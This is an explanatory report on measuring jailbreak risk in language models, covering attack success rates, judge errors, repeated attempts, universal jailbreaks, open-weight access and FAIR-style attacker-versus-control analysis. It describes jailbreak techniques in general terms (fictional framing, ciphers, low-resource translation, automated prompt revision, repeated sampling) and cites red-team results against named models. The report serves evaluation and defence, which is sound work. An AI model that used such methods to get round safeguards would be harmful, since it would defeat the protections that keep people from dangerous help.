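# Measuring jailbreak risk by attacker capability and model resistance

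## What a jailbreak is and how tests count success

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help that its safeguards are meant to prevent. This report covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a chemical weapon or malware, and put further checks around them. Companies, researchers and government bodies attack the models to test these safeguards, and usually publish the result as a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR).

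In a jailbreak, as the survey *SoK* (2026) defines it, an attacker transforms a harmful prompt that the model would normally refuse, and the jailbreak succeeds if the model's reply fulfils the intent of the original prompt. The transformation may use a story, a cipher, or a string of characters that means nothing to a human reader. As a harmless example, suppose a library runs a chatbot that may discuss any detective novel but must never name the murderer. When a reader asks outright who did it, the chatbot politely refuses. The reader then asks for a letter in which the detective explains to the victim's sister how the case ended, and the letter names the butler, which answers the original question.

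### What stands in the way

Safeguards are the measures a developer takes to stop a model from giving harmful help, even to someone who is trying hard to get it. Refusal training trains the model itself to decline. Filters use smaller, separate AI systems, called classifiers, to scan the request, the reply or both, and block what looks dangerous. Some developers also run monitors that check the model's reasoning before it answers.

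Other safeguards act more slowly. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that scan what users write and how they behave, reviews of the accounts these systems flag, and loss of access for some users. The company's policies cover attempts to get around the safeguards as well as harmful uses, so an attacker can lose the account even if the jailbreak fails.

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first set of classifiers, a type of filter, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7% and made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless questions. Developers choose how many of these mistaken refusals to accept. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a wide "safety margin" for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The company set its cybersecurity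 classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that an attacker who gets a little way past them still reaches nothing dangerous.

The 86% and the 4.4% come from the same language model with different safeguards around it, so a resistance figure means little without a description of those safeguards. Here, *target* means the model under attack together with any filters and monitors around it.

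### Who takes part in a test

Besides the target, a test needs an attacker, a set of harmful requests and a judge.

The attacker in a test is a red-teamer, a person or system that attacks a model to find its weaknesses. At the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), staff pose as attackers and try to extract answers that break a company's policies. Other red-teamers are programs, some of which use a second language model to write the attacks.

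The set of requests determines what the attacker is trying to obtain. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, wanted truly hazardous requests that most models would refuse if asked plainly, since a jailbreak is only needed when a model refuses. They tested candidate prompts on twelve models and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. They then ranked these by how many models had answered safely, and human reviewers picked 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, 264 in all.

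The judge decides whether an answer counts as a success. The crudest judge is a list of refusal phrases, and any answer containing none of them counts as a success. More careful judges are trained people or language models with written instructions. Maple and colleagues' judge, a group of language models, scores each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales, one for treating the harmful act as acceptable and one for supplying usable help with it. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale counts as a violation, so an answer that condemns the act and then explains how to do it still counts. A judge has to compare the answer with the original request, not the disguised one. In the library example, the disguised request was for a letter, but a good letter that left out the butler's name would be a failed jailbreak.

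### Two rates under one name

The simplest ASR is a fraction of answers:

$$\text{ASR per attempt}=\frac{\text{answers judged harmful}}{\text{answers judged}}$$

Maple and colleagues use this form and also send every request undisguised as a baseline, because a target may answer some harmful requests without a jailbreak. Across their eight models, 11.08% of answers were unsafe at baseline and 18.65% under attack, so the attacks added about 7.6 percentage points.

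Many other studies give the attacker several attempts at each request and count the request as lost if any attempt works. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write this second rate as

$$\text{ASR within } K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{some attempt } t\le K \text{ has } J(q_i,y_{it})=1\big]$$

where *n* is the number of requests, *q<sub>i</sub>* is one of them, *y<sub>it</sub>* is the target's answer to it on attempt *t*, and *J* is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The bracket is worth 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it does not. The denominator counts requests. The number of attempts appears nowhere in it.

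An invented log of five requests, with ten attempts at each, shows how far apart the two rates can lie.

| Request | Harmful answers in ten attempts | Harmful at the first attempt? | Harmful at least once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | no | no |
| B | 0 | no | no |
| C | 1 | no | yes |
| D | 1 | no | yes |
| E | 4 | yes | yes |

Six of the fifty answers are harmful, a success rate of 12% per attempt. Three of the five requests drew a harmful answer at least once, a success rate of 60% within ten attempts. A tester who had stopped after one attempt at each request would have reported 20%. All three figures are correct, and a paper could give any of them as "the ASR".

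If attempts at a request are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance, which grows to about 60% over 90 attempts even though the attack has not improved. They saw a similar effect when they sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small and now old open model. Their language-model judge found no successes with one answer per request, but counted half of the requests as successes with a hundred answers per request. Some of the hundred answers were incoherent or off topic, so the 50% may overstate the method's success, but repeating the requests clearly had an effect.

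The formula cannot convert one published rate into the other, because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose one target has a 10% chance of answering on every attempt at every request, while another always answers one request in ten and never answers the rest. Both have an ASR of 10% per attempt, but after ten attempts at each request, the first has answered about 65% of requests at least once and the second still only 10%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a milder version of this difference when they varied the randomness of Llama 2's answers. Over most of the range, the one-attempt rate stayed near 20%, while the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with randomness. More randomness had raised some requests from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which adds up over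 49 attempts.

### One bad answer or a reusable key

An attacker who wants to carry out a long technical process needs many accurate answers, so a single harmful one may be of little use. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of AISI distinguishes a model saying something toxic once from "a recipe you can use to consistently get out harmful, accurate information". Such a recipe is a universal jailbreak, meaning one that can be reused and works on most harmful requests in a domain.

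Studies differ on how many requests count as "most". FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models, sets the threshold in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) at more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) required an attack to draw answers to all eight target questions, in detail comparable to what an undefended model would give, and no attack did so in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming. An attack that succeeded on seven of the eight would meet FAR.AI's threshold but not Anthropic's, so the meaning of "no universal jailbreak found" depends on the threshold used.

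Jailbreaks range from those that extract a single answer to universal ones, and people disagree about where some cases fall. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic classes the technique as minor because several weaker models could do the same work without any trick. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, call it an alleged narrow jailbreak, which would be one step more severe on Anthropic's scale, though the dispute was not about how often the technique worked.

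### Fixed attacks, changing attacks, and who holds the weights

A static attack is fixed in advance and does not change in response to the target. While testing the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak written for the previous model worked on the new one unchanged. The MLCommons benchmark is also static, with one prepared message per test and no follow-up. Sending the same message a hundred times is still a static attack.

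An adaptive attack changes in response to the target's answers or its known defences. A human red-teamer who reads a refusal and tries another angle is adapting. A program can also adapt. In one of the eight methods that Nguyen and colleagues ran, a second language model rewrites the prompt after each failure, for up to three rounds, and stops early if a judge reports success. The formula with *K* above assumes that the tenth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, but an adaptive attacker tries to make later attempts more likely to succeed.

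What an attacker can do also depends on his access to the model. Someone who uses a model through its provider's website or programming interface can only exchange text with it, and every message passes through the provider's filters. Someone who has downloaded the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it on his own machine. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove such a model's refusal training, that the person running it can switch off any extra monitors, and that the developer cannot patch a copy it no longer hosts. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about fifteen times easier to compromise than closed ones. There are levels of access in between, such as when a provider lets a customer train the model further.

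A test may allow its attacker to do less than a real attacker could. All eight models in the MLCommons benchmark have public weights, so a real attacker could alter them, but the benchmark only lets its attacker send a message. Its results therefore measure how well the models resist prompting and don't apply to an attacker who alters the model instead.

### The first attempt and the tenth

If one target complies with every harmful request on a list at the first attempt, and another refuses each of the same requests nine times before complying at the tenth, both have an ASR of 100% within ten attempts.

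Counting only first attempts gives success rates of 100% and 0% for the two targets. This makes the second target appear to resist the attack, although it fails against anyone willing to send ten messages. Whether its nine refusals offer any protection depends on the attacker. A script can make ten attempts in moments, while a bored user may give up after two. If the provider closes accounts after a few suspicious messages, even a persistent user may never reach the tenth.

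AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so counting the systems broken would give them all the same score. But the effort required can differ widely. Of two leading systems released six months apart, the earlier took an expert ten minutes to break using a publicly known weakness, while the later took over seven hours and an attack that the team had to invent. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well. The difference in time makes it hard to treat the two results as the same, although Davies of AISI calls the time his team needs "a pretty rough metric", and the comparison covers only one team and two systems.

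Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It scores a jailbreak that works on the first or second try as more serious than one that needs skilled prompting and many retries. The draft also separates skill with language models from expertise in the harmful field, since an attacker may have one without the other. But the scale grades jailbreaks that someone has already found, and it doesn't specify how to describe the target.

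Test results could also report which attackers succeed and how much effort they need, measured in queries, computing, money or skilled hours. Such reporting would need a way of describing attackers that fits real people as well as red-teamers, and a measure of effort on which two competent teams testing the same target would roughly agree. It would also have to account for tests in which nobody succeeded, where we know only how much effort the attackers made before they stopped. And it would have to give a developer or regulator information that an ASR reported with its number of attempts does not. If effort turned out to depend mostly on the individual red-teamer, test results should not be reported this way.

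## What a single attack success rate leaves out

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large open-weight model whose hacking ability it had curbed (Deccan Chronicle, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). Two weeks later FAR.AI published a test of the model's safeguards, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026). The model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, but with up to 99.4% under one reusable attack. The attack worked in every domain the researchers tested, including chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

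Both percentages are correct for the same model. The first applies to people who simply ask, and the second to people who have the attack. An average would describe neither group. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers often rank models and attacks by success rates that measure different things, as these two do, or that measure the intended thing badly.

### What the percentage estimates

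An attack success rate (ASR) estimates what Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability, which is the chance that an attack succeeds on a request drawn from some population of harmful requests. Similarly, if 65% of patients in a medical trial are alive after three years on a new drug, doctors treat that figure as an estimate of the survival rate in a wider population that includes future patients.

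To define that probability, a tester has to say what counts as success, which population the requests come from, and what conditions the attacker works under, including resources and knowledge of the target. The tester also has to say whether one success in several attempts is enough. Many papers omit some of this, so readers can't tell what the percentage estimates.

Two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing and each ASR measures its own probability accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity. A trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would lack conceptual coherence, and recruiting more patients would not fix this.

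Jailbreak papers have compared attacks that were given different numbers of tries. In a 2023 study, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack on the 13B version of Llama 2, and 31% for a rival. For each request, their attack could pick the most promising of 392 answers, while the rival got one. Even a 1% chance of success per answer gives about a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries, so the two figures are weak evidence of which attack is better.

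Repeating an undisguised request can work about as well as using a strong jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 such requests to the 7B version of Llama 2, fifty times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, the best method scored 88% and most of the others scored below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, anyone reporting a best-of-fifty score for a new jailbreak ought to show that it beats sending the undisguised request fifty times.

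### How a ranking reverses

The details of a test can easily decide which target looks safer. Suppose a tester sends 100 requests to targets A and B, 80 for help with fraud and 20 for help with weapons. On a single attempt, A answers 40% of the fraud requests and 5% of the weapons requests, while B answers 20% and 15%. If the judge makes no mistakes, A's ASR is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%, and B's is 19%.

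| Test | ASR of A | ASR of B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 fraud and 20 weapons requests, one attempt, perfect judge | 33% | 19% | B |
| Same, but 20 fraud and 80 weapons requests | 12% | 16% | A |
| As in the top row, but the judge mistakes a fifth of B's refusals for help | 33% | 35% | A |
| As in the top row, but with three attempts | 33% | 47% | A |

In the last row, we assume that A always gives the same reply to the same request, so repeating a request doesn't help the attacker. B's replies vary, and three independent attempts at each request draw at least one harmful answer for 49% of the fraud requests and 39% of the weapons requests.

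Only the test with the faulty judge contains an error, and the other three differ because they measure different things. Which of their rankings matters to a developer depends on whether likely attackers want help with fraud or weapons, and on how often they will try again.

Request sets can also include requests that models don't need to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues reused 160 requests from the earlier comparison of 17 methods, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, they found that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The earlier comparison had reported its highest success rate on OpenAI's models, over 80%, in this category.

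### When the judge makes mistakes

If α is the true success probability, the ASR a judge will report on average is

$$\text{expected ASR}=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues take two targets that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. On one target the judge recognises 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures, which gives an ASR of 46%. On the other it recognises 90% and miscounts 30%, which gives 60%. The targets are equally safe, and a tester who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would find nothing amiss.

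Published results show differences this large. Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose figures Chouldechova and colleagues cite, scored one attack on two Claude models with two judges. A rule-based judge put the attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge built on ChatGPT put it at 64% and 36%, so which model looked safer depended on the judge.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of the judge more systematically, using eight attacks, three small open models and 50 requests. They compared three judges: a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences, and the language model Qwen3-30B with written scoring instructions. An attack that translates requests into languages with few speakers scored 96.0% with the phrase list, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with Qwen3. It ranked first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under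 the third. The team read 50 of one model's final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal phrase, so the phrase list counts them as successes.

The classifier was not always more lenient than Qwen3. For an attack based on fictional scenarios, it gave a success rate of 0%, while Qwen3 gave 37.3%. The two may have used different criteria for success, and the experiment had no independent human labels to show which was right.

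A judge's mistakes distort the success rate more when each request is tried many times. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed answers as successes, and that these mistakes are independent. With 50 answers per request, it would count about 39.5% of requests as successes even if the target never gave a harmful answer. In the team's own test, with a hundred answers to each undisguised request, Qwen3 counted half of the requests as successes, the classifier 80%, and the phrase list 100%. One of the researchers read the answers and put the figure at about 42%, using his own informal standard.

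Changing the number of attempts also reversed a ranking. On the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64%, against 32% for the fictional-scenario attack, but the rewriting attack could use up to 25 answers from the target and the fictional-scenario attack only one. When the team allowed each at most five answers, the rewriting attack scored 16% and the fictional-scenario attack 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. The team ran each experiment once, and Qwen3 had helped to build two of the eight attacks that it later judged. The exact percentages may therefore be unreliable, but the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is too wide for that to matter much.

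### One attack, many settings

Most automated attacks have settings, such as how many rounds of revision they run or which template they start from. Authors usually publish the result for the best setting they found, and later papers treat it as the strength of the attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two further numbers. The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) shows how far the best setting lies above the average one:

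$$\text{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

Union coverage (UC) is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds:

$$\text{UC}=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{v\in V}S(v)\right|}{|P|}$$

Here *V* is the set of settings tested, *S*(*v*) is the set of requests on which setting *v* succeeds, and *P* is the full set of requests. An invented attack with three settings and five requests illustrates both.

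| Request | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | success | failure |
| B | success | failure | failure |
| C | success | failure | failure |
| D | failure | success | failure |
| E | failure | failure | failure |
| ASR | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The best ASR is 60% and the mean is 33.3%, so the VSM is (60 − 33.3) / 60 = 0.44. Four of the five requests succeed under at least one setting, so union coverage is 80%. Reporting only the 60% would leave out request D, on which the best setting fails but another succeeds.

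Maple, Kumar and Tapwal computed both numbers for two attacks, using 100 requests. They ran PAIR, in which a second language model revises the prompt in response to the target's answers, with nine settings on two models. They ran bijection learning, which disguises the request in an invented code, with 36 settings on three models.

| Attack and target | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union coverage |
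|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

Llama-3.1-8B looks fairly resistant when the attack's best single setting succeeds on only 17% of requests. But for 43 of the 100 requests, at least one of the 36 settings worked, so an attacker willing to run all 36 would do far better than the published best case suggests. Some of the increase may have come from repetition, since trying 36 settings also means making 36 attempts. The study has no comparison with 36 runs of the best setting, so its results can't separate the effect of varying the settings from the effect of repeated attempts.

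The VSM is also flawed, because it depends on how many bad settings the tester includes. In the invented table, dropping the useless setting 3 lowers the VSM from 0.44 to 0.17 without changing what an attacker could do. The same happens with real data. On Mistral-7B, most of the 36 settings of bijection learning had success rates near zero. Counting only the six that use the most effective degree of disguise lowers the VSM from 0.80 to about 0.19, with a mean success rate of 65.7%.

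Maple, Kumar and Tapwal want authors to keep reporting the best ASR, which describes the strongest single setting. They answer the obvious objection that this number is enough, since attackers will use the best setting, by arguing that it can't show whether other settings would succeed on the requests that remain. Listing the ASR of each setting doesn't solve this, because readers still can't tell which requests each one broke. Authors who have tried several settings already have the data to publish union coverage, the share of requests broken by at least one setting, so doing so would take very little extra work.

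Both numbers describe a range of attack settings, but attackers don't pick settings at random. A beginner may copy the best one from a published paper, while an expert may design one that nobody has tested. The mean ASR weights all 36 settings equally, although no group of attackers uses them equally often, and it doesn't account for differences in attackers' skill.

For Kimi K3.1 Pro, an average could be badly misleading. If a benchmark had eleven attacks, ten might work no better than asking directly, which succeeds 0.3% of the time, while the eleventh might be the one FAR.AI used, which succeeded up to 99.4% of the time. The mean would then be (10 × 0.3% + 99.4%) / 11, or about 9%, which would make the model look fairly safe. Union coverage would be at least 99.4% and would reveal the weakness, but only because the benchmark included that attack. It still would not show whether a newcomer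 could have found the attack in an afternoon or an expert would have needed a month.

### Why testers keep using it

Researchers still use ASR despite these criticisms, partly because it is easy to measure. Once a team has a set of requests, an attack and an automated judge, it can test each new version of a model with a script and no experts. Another team can repeat the test with the same materials. Nobody has to decide how skilled an attacker is or what an hour of the attacker's time is worth.

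The rate can also support useful comparisons when only the target changes. A developer who sees it jump from 5% to 50% after an update has good reason to investigate. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a fixed protocol is not enough, since the judge may make different mistakes on different targets. They recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each target and correcting for them where necessary. Large differences need less care. For example, ordinary judging errors could hardly explain the gap between 0.3% and 99.4% for Kimi. A red-teamer who only wants to prove that a weakness exists can do so with one working example and doesn't need a rate.

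Nguyen and colleagues would keep the attack success rate but report four things separately: how fully the target complies, how severe the resulting harm could be, what resources the attacker used, and how much the result depends on the settings. A complete guide to shoplifting would rank high on compliance but low on severity, while a partial answer about a nerve agent might rank low on compliance but high on severity. They advise against merging the four into one score because that would hide what each contributed, although other researchers have built the attacker's resources into the metric itself.

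### Comparing each model with itself

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, whose first author is also Carsten Maple, keeps the ASR and sets it beside a baseline for the same model. Maple and colleagues call the difference the Resilience Gap:

$$\text{Resilience Gap}=\text{safe-answer rate at baseline}-\text{safe-answer rate under attack}$$

Both halves use the same requests, judge and generation settings, so a positive gap means the measured rate of unsafe answers rose when the team added the attacks. The definition of an unsafe answer comes from a separate MLCommons safety benchmark, so it is less likely that someone wrote it to suit the attacks.

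Comparing the rates of unsafe answers with and without an attack reveals differences that the attacked rate alone does not show. Under attack, the eight models gave unsafe answers to similar shares of requests about violent crime (16.67%) and sexual content (17.67%). Without an attack, the rates were 1.56% and 20.31%. The attacks therefore account for nearly all the unsafe answers about violent crime, but the models gave unsafe answers about sexual content slightly less often under attack than without it.

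Pairing also removes part of the judge's error. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR in both halves, the formula for the expected ASR gives

$$\text{measured gap}=(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\times\text{true gap}$$

False alarms that occur equally often in both halves cancel out, but the measured gap is still smaller than the true one. Compared with human labels, the benchmark's judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, the measured gap would be less than half the true gap.

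But those error rates can't hold for the benchmark run itself. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers would report about 37.9% unsafe even for a perfectly safe model, yet the overall rate was only 18.65% even under attack. The judge must have flagged a smaller share of safe answers in the benchmark than in the labelled sample. The published figures don't show how much smaller, or whether the share was the same in both halves, so a reader can't correct the gap. Maple and colleagues caution against treating the absolute rates as precise. They consider the judge stable enough to compare models, but accept that its errors may vary between models and attacks.

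The three models with at most 31 billion parameters had a mean gap of about 21 points, nearly three times the overall figure of 7.57. This is a small sample, and the team had used one of the three models both to write prompts for an attack and to choose the attacks' settings, which may have inflated that model's gap.

Three of the five larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to understand the disguised requests. The judge may also have failed to decode some of their answers. The benchmark's data can't distinguish these explanations, and only the first would be a reason for confidence in the safeguards.

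FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that an attacker could reuse one fixed text across many requests to get harmful answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro at scale. A low success rate for eleven fixed attacks is therefore not an upper bound on the success rate of other attacks. The MLCommons team chose the settings that worked best on three other models, but someone attacking DeepSeek-V4-Pro can choose settings by testing them on that model directly.

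## How security analysts compare attackers with controls

An attack success rate describes a set of attacks but not the people who might carry them out. Analysts who assess the security of company networks, cars and smartcards usually describe attackers separately, then compare the attackers' abilities with what a defence can withstand. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) expresses that comparison as a probability, while Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of products, uses points. Neither method was designed for language models, but analysts who use these methods have argued for years about how to rate an attacker, and jailbreak testers can borrow some of their answers.

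### The FAIR risk tree

FAIR splits risk into factors that an analyst can estimate one at a time. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, a standard from an industry consortium, arranges them as a tree, in which each factor depends on those indented below it:

- **Risk**
  - **Loss magnitude:** how much a loss costs
  - **Loss event frequency:** how often attacks cause a loss
    - **Threat event frequency:** how often someone attacks
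      - **Contact frequency:** how often a possible attacker comes across the asset
      - **Probability of action:** the chance that this person then attacks
    - **Susceptibility:** the chance that an attack succeeds
      - **Threat capability:** what the attacker can bring to bear
      - **Resistance strength:** what the controls can withstand

Controls are the people, rules and technology that prevent or limit losses, so a chatbot's refusal training and filters are controls. In FAIR, attacker capability is called threat capability, and resistance is called resistance strength. *The FAIR Model* (2017), a one-page chart from the FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, divides capability into skills (knowledge and experience) and resources (time and materials).

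Susceptibility used to be called "vulnerability", which caused confusion because most security specialists use that word for a flaw in a piece of software. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Risk Terminology* reports that the Open Group now accepts "susceptibility" as a synonym for "vulnerability". A company with mediocre passwords has a weakness, but its susceptibility may still be low if no capable attacker is interested in it.

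With *C* for the attacker's capability and *R* for the resistance of the controls, the definition is

$$\text{susceptibility}=P(\text{loss}\mid\text{attack})=P(C>R)$$

where the vertical bar means "given". The first form suggests counting: if 1,000 people attacked last year and 50 succeeded, susceptibility was 5%. The second is for analysts who lack such records and have to estimate *C* and *R* instead.

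Analysts then multiply susceptibility by the frequency of attacks. In an example from the FAIR Institute's *What Is Vulnerability?*, a company loses ten laptops a year, and each loss has a 1% chance of exposing confidential data. A malicious insider acts only once in ten years but has a 25% chance of exposing it. The laptops are the bigger problem because they cause 0.1 exposures a year and the insider causes 0.025, even though the insider is far more likely to succeed on any one occasion. The Institute's table gives one exposure a year for the laptops, which is evidently a slip.

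### A weight on a rope

The Open Group explains resistance with the example of a rope holding a weight. The rope breaks if the weight exceeds its tensile strength, which depends on how the rope was designed and made. That strength is the same whether the rope is holding 10 pounds or 2,000. If someone picks the weight at random from a pile, the rope's susceptibility is the share of weights in the pile that would break it.

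A control's strength against one kind of attack doesn't show how well it will resist another, just as a rope's tensile strength doesn't show how well it will withstand fire or acid. Anti-virus software, for example, does nothing to stop an employee from committing fraud. A chatbot's filter may stop most attackers who type requests into its website, but it offers no resistance to someone who has downloaded the model and switched the filter off.

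Attacker capability has no unit of measurement, so FAIR ranks attackers by percentile. An attacker at the 75th percentile is more capable than 75% of all attackers. A group of attackers, which FAIR calls a threat community, covers a range of percentiles. *Determining Vulnerability Using Attack Graphs* (Anderson, 2018) gives the example of cyber criminals, who might range from the 60th percentile to the 100th, with most around the 90th.

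Analysts rate a control's resistance on the same percentile scale as an attacker's capability. A password at the 80th percentile should resist 80% of attackers. Analysts usually give a range because they are unsure of the exact figure. Under the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), a control with a range of 70 to 90 should repel every attacker below the 70th percentile and fail against every attacker above the 90th. The result for attackers in between is uncertain.

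### A worked example

Suppose an analyst represents the capability of one community of attackers as a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. The analyst represents the resistance of a model's safeguards as another normal distribution, with a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 10, and assumes that capability and resistance are independent.

An attack succeeds when the difference *C* − *R* is above zero. The mean of that difference is 50 − 65 = −15. Its standard deviation is the square root of 15² + 10², or about 18.0. Zero therefore lies 15 / 18.0 = 0.83 standard deviations above the mean, and

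$$P(C>R)=1-\Phi(0.83)\approx 20\%$$

where Φ(0.83) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below that point. Normal curves have no ends, while percentiles stop at 0 and 100, but so little of either curve falls outside the scale that the answer hardly changes.

Analysts often use simulation instead of the formula. A computer draws one value for capability and one for resistance, and records a success if capability is higher. For example, a capability of 62 against a resistance of 58 is a success, while 45 against 70 is a failure. After thousands of draws, about a fifth will be successes.

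In this example, the average attacker's capability is well below the average resistance, yet one attack in five succeeds. Susceptibility would fall to about 8% if the developer raised the mean resistance to 75, and rise to about 86% if a stronger community, with a mean capability of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, attacked the original safeguards. A reported susceptibility of 20% is therefore incomplete without a description of the attackers.

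The spread in resistance can represent real variation, as among bank accounts with strong and weak passwords, or an analyst's uncertainty about one fixed value. In the second case, if the analyst learned that resistance was exactly 65, susceptibility would drop from 20% to 16%, even though the safeguards hadn't changed. A less certain analyst, using a standard deviation of 25 for resistance, would have put susceptibility at 30%.

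### Two models with the same susceptibility

Whether resistance is fixed or varies also determines what happens when an attacker tries again. Suppose models A and B both have a susceptibility of 5% when each attacker makes one attempt. The most skilled 5% of attackers succeed against model A, and the rest fail however often they try. Each attempt on model B has a 5% chance of success, whoever makes it.

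If an attacker makes 14 independent attempts on model B, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-0.95^{14}\approx 51\%$$

On model A, the chance for an attacker drawn at random is still 5%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attackers out of 1,000, with one attempt each | 50 | about 50 |
| Successful attackers out of 1,000, with 14 attempts each | 50 | about 512 |
| Chance that ten randomly chosen testers, with 14 attempts each, all fail | 60% | less than 0.1% |

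The last row matters to anyone who commissions a test. Ten testers drawn from all attackers will almost certainly find that model B is weak, but more often than not they will find nothing wrong with model A. If all ten came from the most capable 5%, they would all break model A immediately, and the developer might conclude that it had no resistance.

Different precautions suit the two models. If the provider closed accounts after three failed attempts, an attacker's chance against model B would fall from 51% to 14%, as long as opening a new account was difficult. The same rule would not protect model A, because the experts who can break it succeed on the first attempt. The greater risk for model A is that these experts publish their method, since everyone could then use it.

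Real targets probably lie between the two. Llama 2 resembles model B, since it complied with most undisguised requests when Chouldechova and colleagues kept repeating them. The leading system that took AISI's experts over seven hours to break is more like model A.

FAIR can represent both models, but only if the analyst defines what counts as one attack. Both models have a susceptibility of 5% if an attack is a single message, but if it is a session of up to 14 messages, the figures are 5% and 51%.

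### Objections to FAIR

The most basic complaint about FAIR is that force has no natural unit. The Open Group concedes that security controls lack a scale as well defined as the one for rope strength. The FAIR Institute's *Threat Capability and Resistance Strength* leaves the analyst to decide what kind of force matters and how to quantify it. The Institute's 2025 standard calls capability "an abstract measurement (rather than an empirical one)".

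Percentiles avoid the need for a unit, but they make a control's measured resistance depend on which attackers are counted. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attackers can defeat a control, which puts it at the 80th percentile. If another 1,000 people take up hacking and all of them fail, the control moves up to the 90th percentile, although it is exactly as strong as before. A new public tool might also make every attacker better without changing their order, so their percentiles would stay the same while the control became easier to defeat.

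The method can also be circular. To place a control at the 80th percentile of all attackers, an analyst must already believe that 20% of them could defeat it, which is the susceptibility the method was supposed to produce. The calculation adds information only when the analyst applies the figure to a different group of attackers or asks what a stronger control would do.

Critics also say that the inputs are often guesses. Anderson points out that an analyst has to choose minimum, most likely and maximum resistance values for a whole system, and that another analyst may choose quite different ones. Brockway, a security consultant, argues that in large companies the people who write risk assessments often work apart from those who test the defences, so they are probably guessing at what attackers can do.

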